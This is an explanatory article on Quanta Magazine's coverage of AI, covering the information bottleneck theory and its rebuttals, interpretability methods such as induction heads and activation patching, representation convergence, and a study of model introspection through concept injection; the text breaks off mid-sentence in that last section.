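# Quanta Magazine's coverage of AI theory and interpretability

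## The magazine and how it reports on AI

Quanta Magazine is an online magazine about mathematics and basic science. The Simons Foundation, a private philanthropy that Jim and Marilyn Simons set up in New York, launched it in October 2012 as Simons Science News and still funds it. The magazine took its present name in July 2013, after Albert Einstein's description of photons as "quanta of light". Thomas Lin, a former New York Times journalist, was the founding editor and ran the magazine until 2024. Samir Patel, previously editor in chief of the travel and history magazine Atlas Obscura, succeeded him, and Lin stayed on to head a new book imprint, Quanta Books.

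Most of the AI that Quanta Magazine covers is some kind of neural network, a program made of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from data. Since about 2022 these networks have mostly been language models, which developers first train to predict the next piece of text and usually train further to follow instructions. The magazine lists its fields as mathematics, theoretical physics, theoretical computer science and the basic life sciences, and leaves health, technology and engineering to other news organisations. This focus partly explains why so many of its AI articles are about how and why networks learn, and why they so often feature physicists and neuroscientists.

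### Editorial rules and funding

Quanta Magazine says in its mission statement that its staff, who report to the editor in chief, decide which research and researchers to cover. It promises that they edit, copy-edit and fact-check what they publish, and says that nobody outside the news team reviews an article before publication. The magazine also says that it takes no part in the foundation's grants or research, that researchers with foundation money get no preference, and that its articles do not represent the foundation's views.

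Under Quanta's rule on outside review, scientists do not approve articles about their own results, which protects against flattery. No independent expert approves the articles either, so their accuracy depends on the reporter and the in-house fact-checker. The mission statement is the magazine's own description of its practice, and readers can test only the outcome, by comparing an article with the papers it covers.

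All articles are free to read, and the site had over three million visitors in 2016, according to the Simons Foundation's *New Quanta Magazine Website Launched*. Partners abroad have translated articles into six languages. Wired, The Atlantic and other publications reprint them, sometimes under another headline. The World Economic Forum, for example, ran staff writer Natalie Wolchover's *A Common Logic to Seeing Cats and Cosmos* as *How computers learn to recognise patterns* (2014).

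The foundation also supports scientists who work on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers. One is Surya Ganguli, a neuroscientist at Stanford University and an investigator in the Simons Collaboration on the Global Brain. The Simons Foundation's *How Do Deep Networks of AI Learn?* describes his analysis of a very simple network, which learned the pattern that explains most of the variation in the data first, then the next, and the noise last. The same article covers Naftali Tishby of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, whom Quanta had featured in 2017. The foundation's scientific interests therefore overlap with the magazine's subjects. The mission statement rules out preferential treatment, but it has no rule on whether the magazine must tell readers that a featured researcher holds a grant.

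### Formats and writers

AI appears in the magazine in several formats, which support different kinds of claim. The most common is the reported feature, a third-person account of new research with comments from the people who did it and often from others in the field. A feature can establish that some researchers have a result and how they interpreted it at the time, but that picture can become out of date. In March 2023, a feature in Quanta Magazine (2023) covered emergent abilities, skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Eleven months later, Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) covered a study in which the same kind of ability developed gradually, depending on how researchers measured it.

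An interview presents the claims of the person being interviewed, usually without a reply from anyone who disagrees. Quanta Magazine's *Interpretability* listing includes a 2023 interview with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wants people to be able to see how the models behind important decisions reach their results. John Pavlus, a contributing writer, has done several interviews, including one with Ellie Pavlick, who tries to turn philosophical notions such as "meaning" into testable ideas. His Quanta author page lists it under April 2024.

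Explainers set out what most researchers would accept rather than report new results, so they are the safest of the formats to rely on, though they simplify. Pavlus wrote a short one on training, Quanta Magazine's *What Is Machine Learning?* (2024), and a glossary, Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* (2025). Even so, the glossary's 19 terms include "hallucinations" and "reasoning", both of which Pavlus marks as contested.

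The magazine has published two special series on AI. *Wired to Learn* ran as three articles on consecutive days, 19 to 21 September 2017, covering attempts to program curiosity into machines, a self-organised mesh of artificial synapses that could solve simple problems, and Tishby's "information bottleneck" theory of deep learning. The second series, "Science, Promise and Peril in the Age of AI", was far larger and came out on 30 April 2025. According to Quanta's announcement, the computer science desk conceived it and the executive editor, Michael Moyer, led it. It had three parts: "Input" on the origins and workings of AI, "Black Box" on why networks are hard to interpret, and "Output" on the consequences for science and mathematics. It included seven new pieces of reporting, an interactive explainer, a video profile, a set of predictions and the glossary. In an oral history, 19 researchers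 described how ChatGPT had upended natural language processing. Because a series can include both forecasts and reported results, a claim's appearance in one is little indication of how well established it is.

Quanta Magazine's podcasts mostly retell stories the magazine has already published. On *The Quanta Podcast*, Patel talks each week with the people behind those stories, so an episode adds background to an article but is not separate evidence for the result. Other episodes are closer to interviews, such as the one of 1 May 2025, in which Pavlick explained what the language processing of AI models might reveal about human minds.

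In Qualia, the magazine's essay series, writers argue in their own voice. Two of the 2026 essays are about AI. In April, Amanda Gefter wrote about why people tell frightening stories about it, and in July, Pavlus published *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Pavlus interviewed researchers on both sides, as he would for a feature, but he also says which explanation he finds plausible. That judgement is his, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the magazine's finding.

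Quanta's main AI writers work in several formats, so a byline is a poor guide to an article's format. Wolchover wrote the 2014 and 2017 features and is now a columnist; in October 2026 she asked why "attention", a mathematical mechanism in language models, works so well. Pavlus has written explainers, interviews and an essay. Anil Ananthaswamy, a contributing writer, has written much of the coverage of learning theory, including an October 2021 feature that, according to his Quanta author page, linked deep networks to older and better-understood models. Ben Brubaker, the staff writer for computer science, has covered language models since at least 2023. His author page lists two of the April 2025 pieces, including one about why such models are so hard to understand.

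Quanta Magazine also publishes more about AI than it used to. Its *Artificial intelligence* listing has nine items dated between 3 September and 4 November 2026. Five of them cover AI's effect on mathematics and theoretical computer science, including OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. The twelve articles below are a small selection, weighted towards theory, interpretability and the abilities of models.

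| Date | Researchers featured | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Pankaj Mehta, David Schwab | A technique from physics, renormalization, in deep learning |
| 21 September 2017 | Naftali Tishby, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv | The information bottleneck |
| 14 July 2021 | Melanie Mitchell | Why AI needs analogies |
| 16 March 2023 | Deep Ganguli | Emergent abilities |
| 27 April 2023 | Cynthia Rudin | Models that show their work |
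| 25 April 2024 | Ellie Pavlick | Testable versions of "meaning" |
| 7 October 2024 | Lenka Zdeborová | Learning algorithms as physical materials |
| 30 April 2025 | Researchers who borrow methods from neuroscience | Why language models are hard to understand |
| 24 September 2025 | Naomi Saphra | Clues in a model's training history |
| 31 July 2026 | Melanie Mitchell, Subbarao Kambhampati, Sébastien Bubeck | Whether reasoning models reason |
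| 16 October 2026 | Moritz Hardt | What is wrong with AI benchmarks |
| 4 November 2026 | Researchers who inject "thoughts" into language models | Introspection in AI models |

### How a neural network learns

Nearly all of these articles assume the reader has some idea of what happens when a network learns. Brubaker's explainer *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) explains this with a map of two fictional regions, Triangle Territory and Square State, which share an unmarked border. The only information available is a set of points, each with a longitude, a latitude and the name of its region. The task is to find a boundary that puts new points in the right region.

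The simplest tool for this is a single artificial neuron, which is just a mathematical function. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results together with one more number, the bias, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

z = (weight A × longitude) + (weight B × latitude) + bias

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An output near 1 means Triangle Territory, and an output near 0 means Square State. The border is the line where z is 0 and the output is one half. The two weights and the bias set the position and angle of that line. They are the neuron's parameters, which training adjusts.

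Training starts from random parameters. Suppose weight A is −1, weight B is 1 and the bias is 0, and take a known point in Triangle Territory at longitude 2 and latitude 1. Then z is −2 + 1 + 0 = −1 and the output is 0.27, which puts the point in the wrong region. The right output is 1, so the error is 0.73. A standard rule changes each weight by the error times that weight's input times a small step size, and changes the bias by the error times the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become −0.85 and 1.07 and the bias becomes 0.07. The output for the same point rises to 0.36. Two more corrections raise it to 0.46 and then 0.54, which puts the point on the right side of the line. In practice, the algorithm goes through all the known points many times, and the line settles where it makes the fewest serious errors. Pavlus describes the same loop in general terms in Quanta Magazine,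 where one function measures the distance between the actual and desired output and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it.

One neuron can draw only a straight line. Drawing a winding border takes a network, in which neurons are arranged in layers and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A network with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second has thirteen parameters: six weights from the two coordinates to the first three neurons, three weights from those neurons to the last one, and a bias for each of the four. For a given point on the map, the first layer might output 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. Each of these outputs is called an activation. The list of them is the network's representation of that point, and nobody decides in advance what the three numbers should stand for.

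The same idea applies beyond maps. A greyscale picture of 50 by 50 pixels is a list of 2,500 brightness values, so each picture is a point in a space with 2,500 dimensions instead of two, and the pictures of cats fill some complicated region of it. A network is trained to find the border of that region. According to the Simons Foundation, the neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky and his colleagues found that the representations of cat and dog images lie close together in a network's early layers and further apart in the later ones.

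A language model also has to turn words into numbers. Training gives each word or piece of a word an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. In Pavlus's example in Quanta Magazine, "dog" lands near "puppy" and far from "risotto". The network has one output for every possible next piece of text, and training adjusts the parameters to make the piece that actually came next more probable. OpenAI pretrained the model behind ChatGPT in this way on hundreds of billions of words, then used people's feedback to shape it for conversation. A patient person could work out what each neuron contributes to the border in a network with thirteen parameters, but nobody can do this by inspection for the largest models, which have trillions.

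The test of a trained network is generalization, its success on data it was not trained on. Imagine 100 known points on the map, of which the network trains on 80. If it places most of the other 20 correctly, it has found something like the real border. A boundary that looped around each of the 80 points separately, including any that a surveyor had put in the wrong region, would score perfectly in training but do badly on the 20. Researchers call this overfitting. Large networks generalize well even though they often have many more parameters than training examples and could overfit by memorizing every example. Explaining why they generalize is the main aim of deep learning theory, the mathematical study of how networks with many layers learn.

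## A theory of why deep learning works, and what became of it

In an early attempt to explain generalization, the physicists Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab compared deep learning with renormalization, a way to describe a large system without tracking every part of it. Natalie Wolchover wrote about their work in December 2014. In a magnet, for example, physicists replace each small block of atoms with one average value, then group the averages into larger blocks, and repeat until only the large-scale behaviour is left. Mehta and Schwab showed that the "deep belief net", a type of network invented by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, works exactly like renormalization in one case. When they applied the network to a model of a magnet at its critical point, where the magnetic pattern looks similar at every scale, it learned a procedure resembling renormalization by itself.

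This result is hard to extend to photographs. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist at New York University, pointed out to Wolchover in 2017 that the natural world does not repeat itself at every scale. Faces, for example, contain eyes rather than smaller faces, so he doubted that renormalization explains why networks do so well on natural images. Naftali Tishby, who read Mehta and Schwab's paper in 2014, thought one broader idea covered both renormalization and deep learning, since both discard detail and keep what is relevant. He had helped to define "relevant" mathematically fifteen years earlier.

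### The information bottleneck

Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek set out the definition in 1999. It relies on mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values. If X and Y are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x) times p(y), so every logarithm is 0 and the mutual information is 0.

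Let X be the input, Y the correct label and T the network's representation of the input. The best representation is the one that minimizes

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the amount of information T stores about the input, and the second is the amount it stores about the label. The number β sets how many bits about the input are worth storing to gain one bit about the label.

Suppose there are four equally likely photos. Two show dogs, and one of the dog photos and one of the others have a house in the background. Recording which photo it is takes 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions identify it: whether it shows a dog and whether it shows a house. Recording only the label, dog or not, takes 1 bit.

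| What T stores | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective when β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photo it is | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| House or no house | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog or no dog | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The label alone gets the lowest score. It keeps the one bit that matters, as the full record does, but stores half as much information about the input. This holds for any β, although storing nothing scores even lower when β is below 1. The information bottleneck bound is the most information a representation can hold about the label for a given amount of information about the input, and "dog or no dog" reaches it.

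### The 2017 experiments

In 2015 Tishby and his student Noga Zaslavsky proposed that deep networks solve this problem as they train. Tishby and another student, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, tested the idea in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). Wolchover's Quanta article of 21 September 2017 describes one of their experiments, on small networks with 282 connections that learned from 3,000 examples to label inputs 1 or 0. The researchers tracked I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for each layer throughout training.

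They reported that training had two phases. In a short fitting phase, the network learned to label its training data, and the amount of information it held about the input stayed level or rose slightly. In a much longer compression phase, this amount fell while performance on new data improved. By the end, the layers had converged to the theoretical bound.

Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv attributed the compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the network's connection strengths using a few examples at a time. For example, some dog photos have houses in the background and others do not, so successive photos push the connection strengths in different directions. The result is a random walk in which the network loses the accidental link between dogs and houses but keeps the features that predict the label. Tishby summed this up as "the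 most important part of learning is actually forgetting".

An obvious concern was the network's small size, at only 282 connections. The article also mentions newer experiments, not yet in the paper, on a network with 330,000 connections that learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images. The researchers saw the same two phases, with a sharper transition between them, and Tishby told Wolchover he was now "completely convinced" that the phenomenon was general.

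Early in the article, headlined "New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning", is an email from Hinton telling Tishby that the idea "may be the answer to a really major puzzle". Wolchover was more careful in the text, limiting the findings to the cases studied and saying it was still unknown whether there were other routes to generalization. She also quoted two researchers with doubts. Andrew Saxe, then at Harvard University, noted that some very large networks generalize well without a drawn-out compression phase. Tishby answered that those networks were not standard. Brenden Lake, a psychologist and data scientist at New York University, doubted the link to human learning, because children can recognise a new written character after seeing it once and don't need a long period of compression.

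### Saxe's test

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks go through two phases, whether compression causes generalization, and whether random sampling causes compression. They concluded in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, first presented at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, that none of these claims holds in general.

Saxe's team first reran the small experiment with Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own code and got the same two phases. Then they changed the activation function, which turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output. The original network used tanh, which maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1. The team replaced it with ReLU, a common choice in practice, which outputs 0 for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged. In the ReLU layers, information about the input rose throughout training, yet the network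 did well on new data. The team found the same contrast in larger networks trained on MNIST.

Their explanation starts with how researchers measure the information. A network's activations are so precise that two different inputs almost never produce the same ones, so in principle each layer identifies its input exactly, and the mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs. To get a finite number, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each neuron's output into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, treating all values in a bin as the same.

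When a tanh neuron with a single weight starts training with that weight small, its outputs cluster near 0 and fill few bins. As training increases the weight, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. Once the weight is very large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so only two bins are in use and the measured information falls to about 1 bit, although 30 bins could record up to 4.9. With ReLU, positive outputs have no upper limit, so they keep spreading and the measured information keeps rising. Much of the "forgetting" therefore came from the combination of tanh and the bins, which were part of the measurement and not of the network.

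Saxe and his colleagues also found that compression and generalization don't always occur together. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data compressed but overfitted, while some very simple linear networks generalized well without compressing. To test whether compression depends on random sampling, the team trained networks on the full dataset at every step, and the tanh networks compressed as before.

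Part of Tishby's intuition survived. Saxe and colleagues gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 that were pure noise. The network's information about the noise rose and then fell, but the fall happened while the network was fitting the useful inputs, not in a separate phase afterwards. Its total information about the input showed no compression. Saxe's team also accepted that the bottleneck principle might help in designing new training methods, especially for networks with built-in noise.

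Wolchover reported in 2017 that Saxe was sceptical of the theory, but her article has no later note about his tests of it, which led him to reject its main claims. It is unclear whether Quanta reported the rebuttal elsewhere.

### The dispute over measurement

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on a public forum while the paper was still under review. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, quote their complaint that Saxe's team "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". The reply included a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe's team tried two other ways to estimate the information and still found no compression. Another group then tested the ReLU example with a new estimator and did find it. Of the 21 empirical studies Lorenzen and his colleagues list, six found a compression phase, six did not, and nine had mixed results.

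They restricted each neuron to 256 possible output values during both training and measurement. This made the network itself discrete, so they could calculate the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. They trained the network on the original task 50 times with tanh and 50 times with ReLU. The output layer compressed with both functions. Among the hidden layers, only the last one compressed with tanh, and none did with ReLU. This supports Saxe on ReLU, but shows that the compression in the original tanh network was not purely an artefact of the bins.

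Another result limits how much the theory can explain. On MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues did find slight compression in a ReLU network, but they had forced its data through a layer of two neurons, and its accuracy reached only about 90%. Networks without such a narrow layer exceeded 95% accuracy, yet lost almost no information between layers.

Shwartz-Ziv's 2022 doctoral thesis under Tishby, who died in 2021, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, still describes a fast fitting phase followed by slow compression. But in 2020 he and Alex Alemi, a Google researcher who had welcomed the theory in Wolchover's article, had found no compression phase in the infinitely wide networks they studied.

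### Attempts to revive the theory

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, tried to repair the theory by changing what it measures. Their version is based on synergy, the information that inputs give only in combination. The standard example is a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. If both inputs are random, either one alone gives 0 bits about the output, but the two together give the full 1 bit. With the new measure, they found compression for all five activation functions they tested, but with the standard measure they found it only for tanh. They also found that image networks with more synergy had a smaller gap between training and test performance. This may turn out to be a better theory, but it does not show that the 2017 claims were right, because a different quantity falls. They also still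 used bins to estimate that quantity.

The strongest recent support for Tishby comes from language models. In *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), Conklin, Hosking and colleagues examined copies of the OLMo 2 models saved throughout training. Here the input is the text so far and the label is the text that follows. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters first gained information about the following text, then slowly lost information about the input and moved towards the bound. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the fitting phase but then drifted slowly away from the bound. Across 47 open models, those with more useful information per bit stored tended to score higher on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52.

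So two phases can occur in networks far larger than any that Tishby tested. But a correlation across models cannot show whether compression causes the better scores. The measurements also use a smoothed form of binning, and Conklin and colleagues present them as useful for comparing models, not as the true amount of information inside one. And not every network has to end up at the bound. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites Saxe's work on this point, along with evidence that even the late layers of language models hold very rich information.

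### Tishby's remark on cryptography

Tishby also used the theory to argue that deep learning can solve problems such as vision and speech, in which a network can discard noise without losing the answer. He contrasted these with logical problems such as code-breaking, in which a change in one variable can alter the whole result. "I don't think deep learning will ever help me break cryptographic codes," he told Quanta Magazine.

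On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and have not published their methods.

An earlier case better shows how a language model can do such work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme not yet in use. Several copies of the model Claude Mythos Preview reviewed the research literature, worked through the mathematics and ran computational experiments, with occasional human guidance. In about 60 hours they found and checked a way to exploit a symmetry in HAWK's design. For the smallest version of the scheme, this cut the expected computation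 needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

Taken literally, Tishby's prediction was wrong, because deep learning has helped people find weaknesses in cryptography. But his argument fits a narrower task, in which a network receives coded messages and must learn to output the key or the original text. In the HAWK attack, the model instead developed a mathematical argument and used ordinary programs for the exact calculations, so the attack provides little evidence about whether a network can learn a function in which every bit matters. Tishby was wrong to infer from the limits of that kind of learning that deep learning would not help at all.

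### Three later theories

Quanta has since covered other explanations of why large networks work. Anil Ananthaswamy's October 2021 feature was about kernel machines, an older kind of model that makes predictions by comparing a new input x with each training example:

f(x) = a₁K(x₁,x) + a₂K(x₂,x) + … + aₙK(xₙ,x)

K is a fixed measure of similarity, and training sets only the weights a₁ to aₙ. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler proved that an infinitely wide network, trained in the usual way from a suitable random start, is equivalent to a kernel machine. Researchers can therefore calculate exactly what such a network will learn, and Shwartz-Ziv used the same mathematics to derive formulas for mutual information. The equivalence is less informative about real networks, which have finite width, because their representations change substantially during training while K stays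 fixed.

In February 2022 the magazine covered a proof by Sébastien Bubeck, who would defend reasoning models in its pages in 2026, and Mark Sellke. They asked why networks need so many more parameters than training examples. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but the fit may be jagged, so that a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output. Let L be the largest change in output per unit change in input, d the number of values in each input, and p the number of parameters. For noisy data, Bubeck and Sellke proved that a network which fits the examples closely must have, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

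L ≥ √(nd / p)

A smooth fit requires about as many parameters as the number of training examples times the dimension of each example. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so a smooth fit would take about 47 million parameters, compared with 60,000 to fit the data at all. The proof explains why a smooth fit requires a large network, but it does not show that training will find such a fit or that the fit will generalize.

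Ananthaswamy's January 2024 article was about a theory of emergent abilities in language models. Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind represented skills and pieces of text as two sets of points, with random links from each text to the skills needed to understand it. They assumed that prediction errors fall as models grow, at the rate researchers had already observed. It follows that larger models should improve at combinations of skills as well as at single ones. A set of 1,000 skills forms more than 41 billion groups of four, too many for the training data to include them all. Arora, Goyal and their colleagues tested the theory by asking models to write short texts that used several randomly chosen skills at once, and GPT-4 did much better than smaller models. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 was not just repeating its training data.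 Because the theory assumes that prediction errors fall as models grow, it does not explain why larger models make better predictions.

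## Looking inside language models

Interpretability research studies how a particular trained model arrives at a particular answer, which the general theories of neural networks in the previous section do not explain. In Quanta's interpretability listing, the earliest article about the inside of a language model is from April 2022.

### Small models and transparent models

Quanta's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) covers two papers from Anthropic on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer contains ordinary neurons and attention heads, which move information from one word to another. Full-scale models have hundreds of heads working together, so the researchers built tiny models with no neuron layers and only one or two layers of heads, and worked out what the heads did.

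Take the unfinished sentence "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A one-layer model can complete it with "Smith". Its head starts from the last word, looks back for a word that training has linked to "Doctor", such as a common surname, and copies it to the output. This fails if the name is the made-up "Gigamuru", because the model never saw that word in training and has no link to follow. A two-layer model can still complete the sentence:

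1. A head in the first layer attaches to each word a record of the word before it, so "Gigamuru" now carries the record "comes after Doctor".
2. A head in the second layer starts from the final "Doctor", looks for a word with that record, finds "Gigamuru" and copies it to the output.

The researchers call the head in the second layer an induction head. Its rule is that if B followed A earlier in the text, B will probably follow A again, even for words the model did not see in training. This rule helps explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without changing its parameters. For example, if the prompt gives the answer to 48 plus 76 and then repeats the sum, an induction head can supply "124" without doing any arithmetic.

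It is less certain how much induction heads explain in large models. According to the article, the researchers showed that the heads are involved in more novel kinds of in-context learning, such as learning to translate. Their paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), describes the evidence as strong and causal for small models without neuron layers, but only correlational for larger ones. Jacob Hilton of OpenAI was similarly cautious in the article, saying only that the heads "seem to be involved".

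Cynthia Rudin of Duke University wants developers to build models that people can understand, rather than try to explain a "black box" after training. In Quanta Magazine's April 2023 interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, she argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because if they were always right, people could use them instead of the black box.

Rudin's main example is a neural network that reads mammograms. It compares part of a new image with part of an image it was trained on, and a radiologist can check the comparison. She says this did not reduce accuracy against the standard benchmarks. She also describes an earlier model that predicted manhole fires for New York's power company. Company staff saw that it relied on the number of neutral cables, which made no sense to them, and this led them to discover a flaw in the database.

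Rudin used to think this effort was worthwhile mainly for high-stakes decisions, but ChatGPT led her to think that large language models need it too. She was still arguing against black boxes in AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026). But her successes are with medical images, brain scans and small predictive models, and in the interview she had no comparable language model to cite. Her argument about explanations also applies mainly to those meant to cover everything a model does. The account of induction heads covers one behaviour, so it could be entirely correct without being able to replace the model.

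### Copying activations from one prompt to another

By 2025, researchers had moved on to full-sized models. Ben Brubaker's article *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (30 April 2025) covers mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by examining and altering its internal parts. Researchers can read every parameter and activation in a model, but these numbers alone don't explain what it does. They learn more by changing an activation and seeing how the output changes.

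One way to do this is activation patching, which Brubaker compares to copying and pasting mental states. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model handles the location of the Eiffel Tower. She runs the model three times, with these invented results:

| Run | Prompt | Intervention | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Eiffel Tower is in the city of | None; she records the activations | 0.90 |
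| 2 | The Colosseum is in the city of | None | 0.01 |
| 3 | The Colosseum is in the city of | She replaces one component's activation with the one from run 1 | 0.70 |

In run 3, the rest of the model computes as usual from the altered activation. A simple score for the component is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the copied activation closes:

(0.70 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.78

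A score near 1 means that copying this component's activation was nearly enough to change the answer from Rome to Paris, and a score near 0 means it made little difference. Repeating the third run for each component and each word maps where the relevant information is. Researchers have used the technique to find where models store certain facts.

Brubaker then describes several findings that make such maps hard to interpret. Even when there is strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one part, researchers can sometimes change its answers about that concept by editing a different part. These results are compatible because patching shows only that changing one part was enough to alter the answer, and changing other parts might also work. A map of where a fact is stored can therefore be a poor guide to where to edit it.

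Researchers have also found models with many separate clusters of components that do the same job. If three clusters can each produce the right answer alone, switching off any one leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that none matters.

When researchers switch off one component of a language model, other components can change their behaviour and take over its work, which researchers call "emergent self-repair". So a small effect from switching off a component is weak evidence that it was idle. Models also sometimes use different procedures for variations of the same task, for no obvious reason, so an explanation that works for one set of prompts may fail on similar ones.

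Brubaker's article does not name the researchers behind these puzzles or the models they studied. It also does not cover how common the problems are or whether they are worse in larger models.

Naomi Saphra, then a research fellow at Harvard University, thinks part of the problem is that researchers study models only after training. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she compares this to studying an animal without its evolutionary history. For example, switching off a neuron may ruin a model's French just because the neuron interacts strongly with many other parts of the model, even if it has nothing to do with French.

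Saphra's best evidence concerns networks that classify images. Some of their neurons respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers prevented these neurons from developing during training, the networks performed better. Saphra suggests that such features may be vestigial, left over from an early stage of learning.

Saphra also studies when internal structures appear during training. In a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words, one kind of structure developed just before the model improved quickly at some difficult points of grammar. This timing suggests a causal link, but a third change could have caused both. She therefore compares many training runs that differ only in their random starting parameters. If the runs with more of some structure also generalize better, the link is much less likely to be a coincidence.

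This method is expensive, and few people can use it on the best models. Companies rarely release versions saved partway through training, and multiple training runs of a large model are even rarer. The OLMo 2 models, mentioned earlier in connection with the information bottleneck, are an exception in that researchers can examine their saved versions.

### Do different models converge?

Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) covers a proposal by four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that models that learn from different data end up with similar representations. In *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a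 cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the researchers' version, the shadows are text and images, which are all the models have access to.

Comparing two models' activations directly is useless, because the fifth neuron in one has no connection with the fifth neuron in the other. Researchers instead compare relationships within each model. They treat each representation as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and measure how closely two arrows a and b point in the same direction:

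similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. Suppose two models process four words and produce these similarities:

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| dog, wolf | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| cat, wolf | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| dog, jellyfish | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cat, jellyfish | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| wolf, jellyfish | 0.1 | 0.1 |

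The correlation between the two columns is about 0.95, which suggests that the models are nearly identical. Another method is to check whether each word has the same nearest neighbour in both models. The neighbours differ only for "dog", whose nearest word is "cat" in model A and "wolf" in model B, so the models agree on three words out of four, or 0.75. The choice of method can therefore change how similar two models appear.

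The same approach works for a vision model and a language model if a picture and its caption are treated as the same item. Huh tested five vision models and 11 language models of various sizes on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The more powerful the models were, the more similar their representations were. Earlier studies had found a similar trend among vision models alone, but models of one type may have picked up the same quirks from their training data. That explanation is less plausible when one model has seen only images and the other only text.

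Christopher Wolfram of the University of Chicago told the magazine that a result from one dataset might not hold on a stranger one. Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four MIT researchers, objected that Wikipedia captions describe their pictures, so the two contain nearly the same information by design. Much of what people see, by contrast, does not translate into words, he said: "There is a reason why you go to an art museum instead of just ..." Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia doubts that any simple explanation will fit a system with a trillion parameters.

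Isola accepts that the matter is far from settled, but replies that science looks for universals, so he finds similarities between models' representations more informative than differences. That is a reasonable way to choose what to study, but it does not answer Efros's objection. Huh's test supports the claim that better models have more similar representations of what pictures and captions have in common. To show that they are converging on a single model of reality, researchers would also need to find growing similarity on material where images and text carry different information.

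Later work has the same limitation. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes seven independently trained models whose representations all reflected the same periodic organisation of chemistry. Because all seven are models of materials, their agreement is less surprising than agreement between image and text models. A shared structure can still be useful without being universal, and researchers have already found a way to translate sentence representations from one language model to another.

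In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue that interpretability researchers mistake abstractions and statistical artefacts for concrete things. This is a fair warning about similarity scores, which depend on a researcher's choice of method and data. It applies less to activation patching, because changing the activations changes what the model does.

### Can a model report its own internal states?

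The most recent of these articles, *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026), is about introspection. Conversation alone is a bad test of it, because a language model trained on people's descriptions of their thoughts can produce a convincing description whether or not it reflects anything inside the model. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried to get around this by putting a known "thought" into a model and asking the model about it. He described this method, which he called concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

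To find the pattern of activations for "bread", for instance, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for other words in the same prompt:

v = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

Next he told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model answered, he added a multiple of v to the activations h in one layer:

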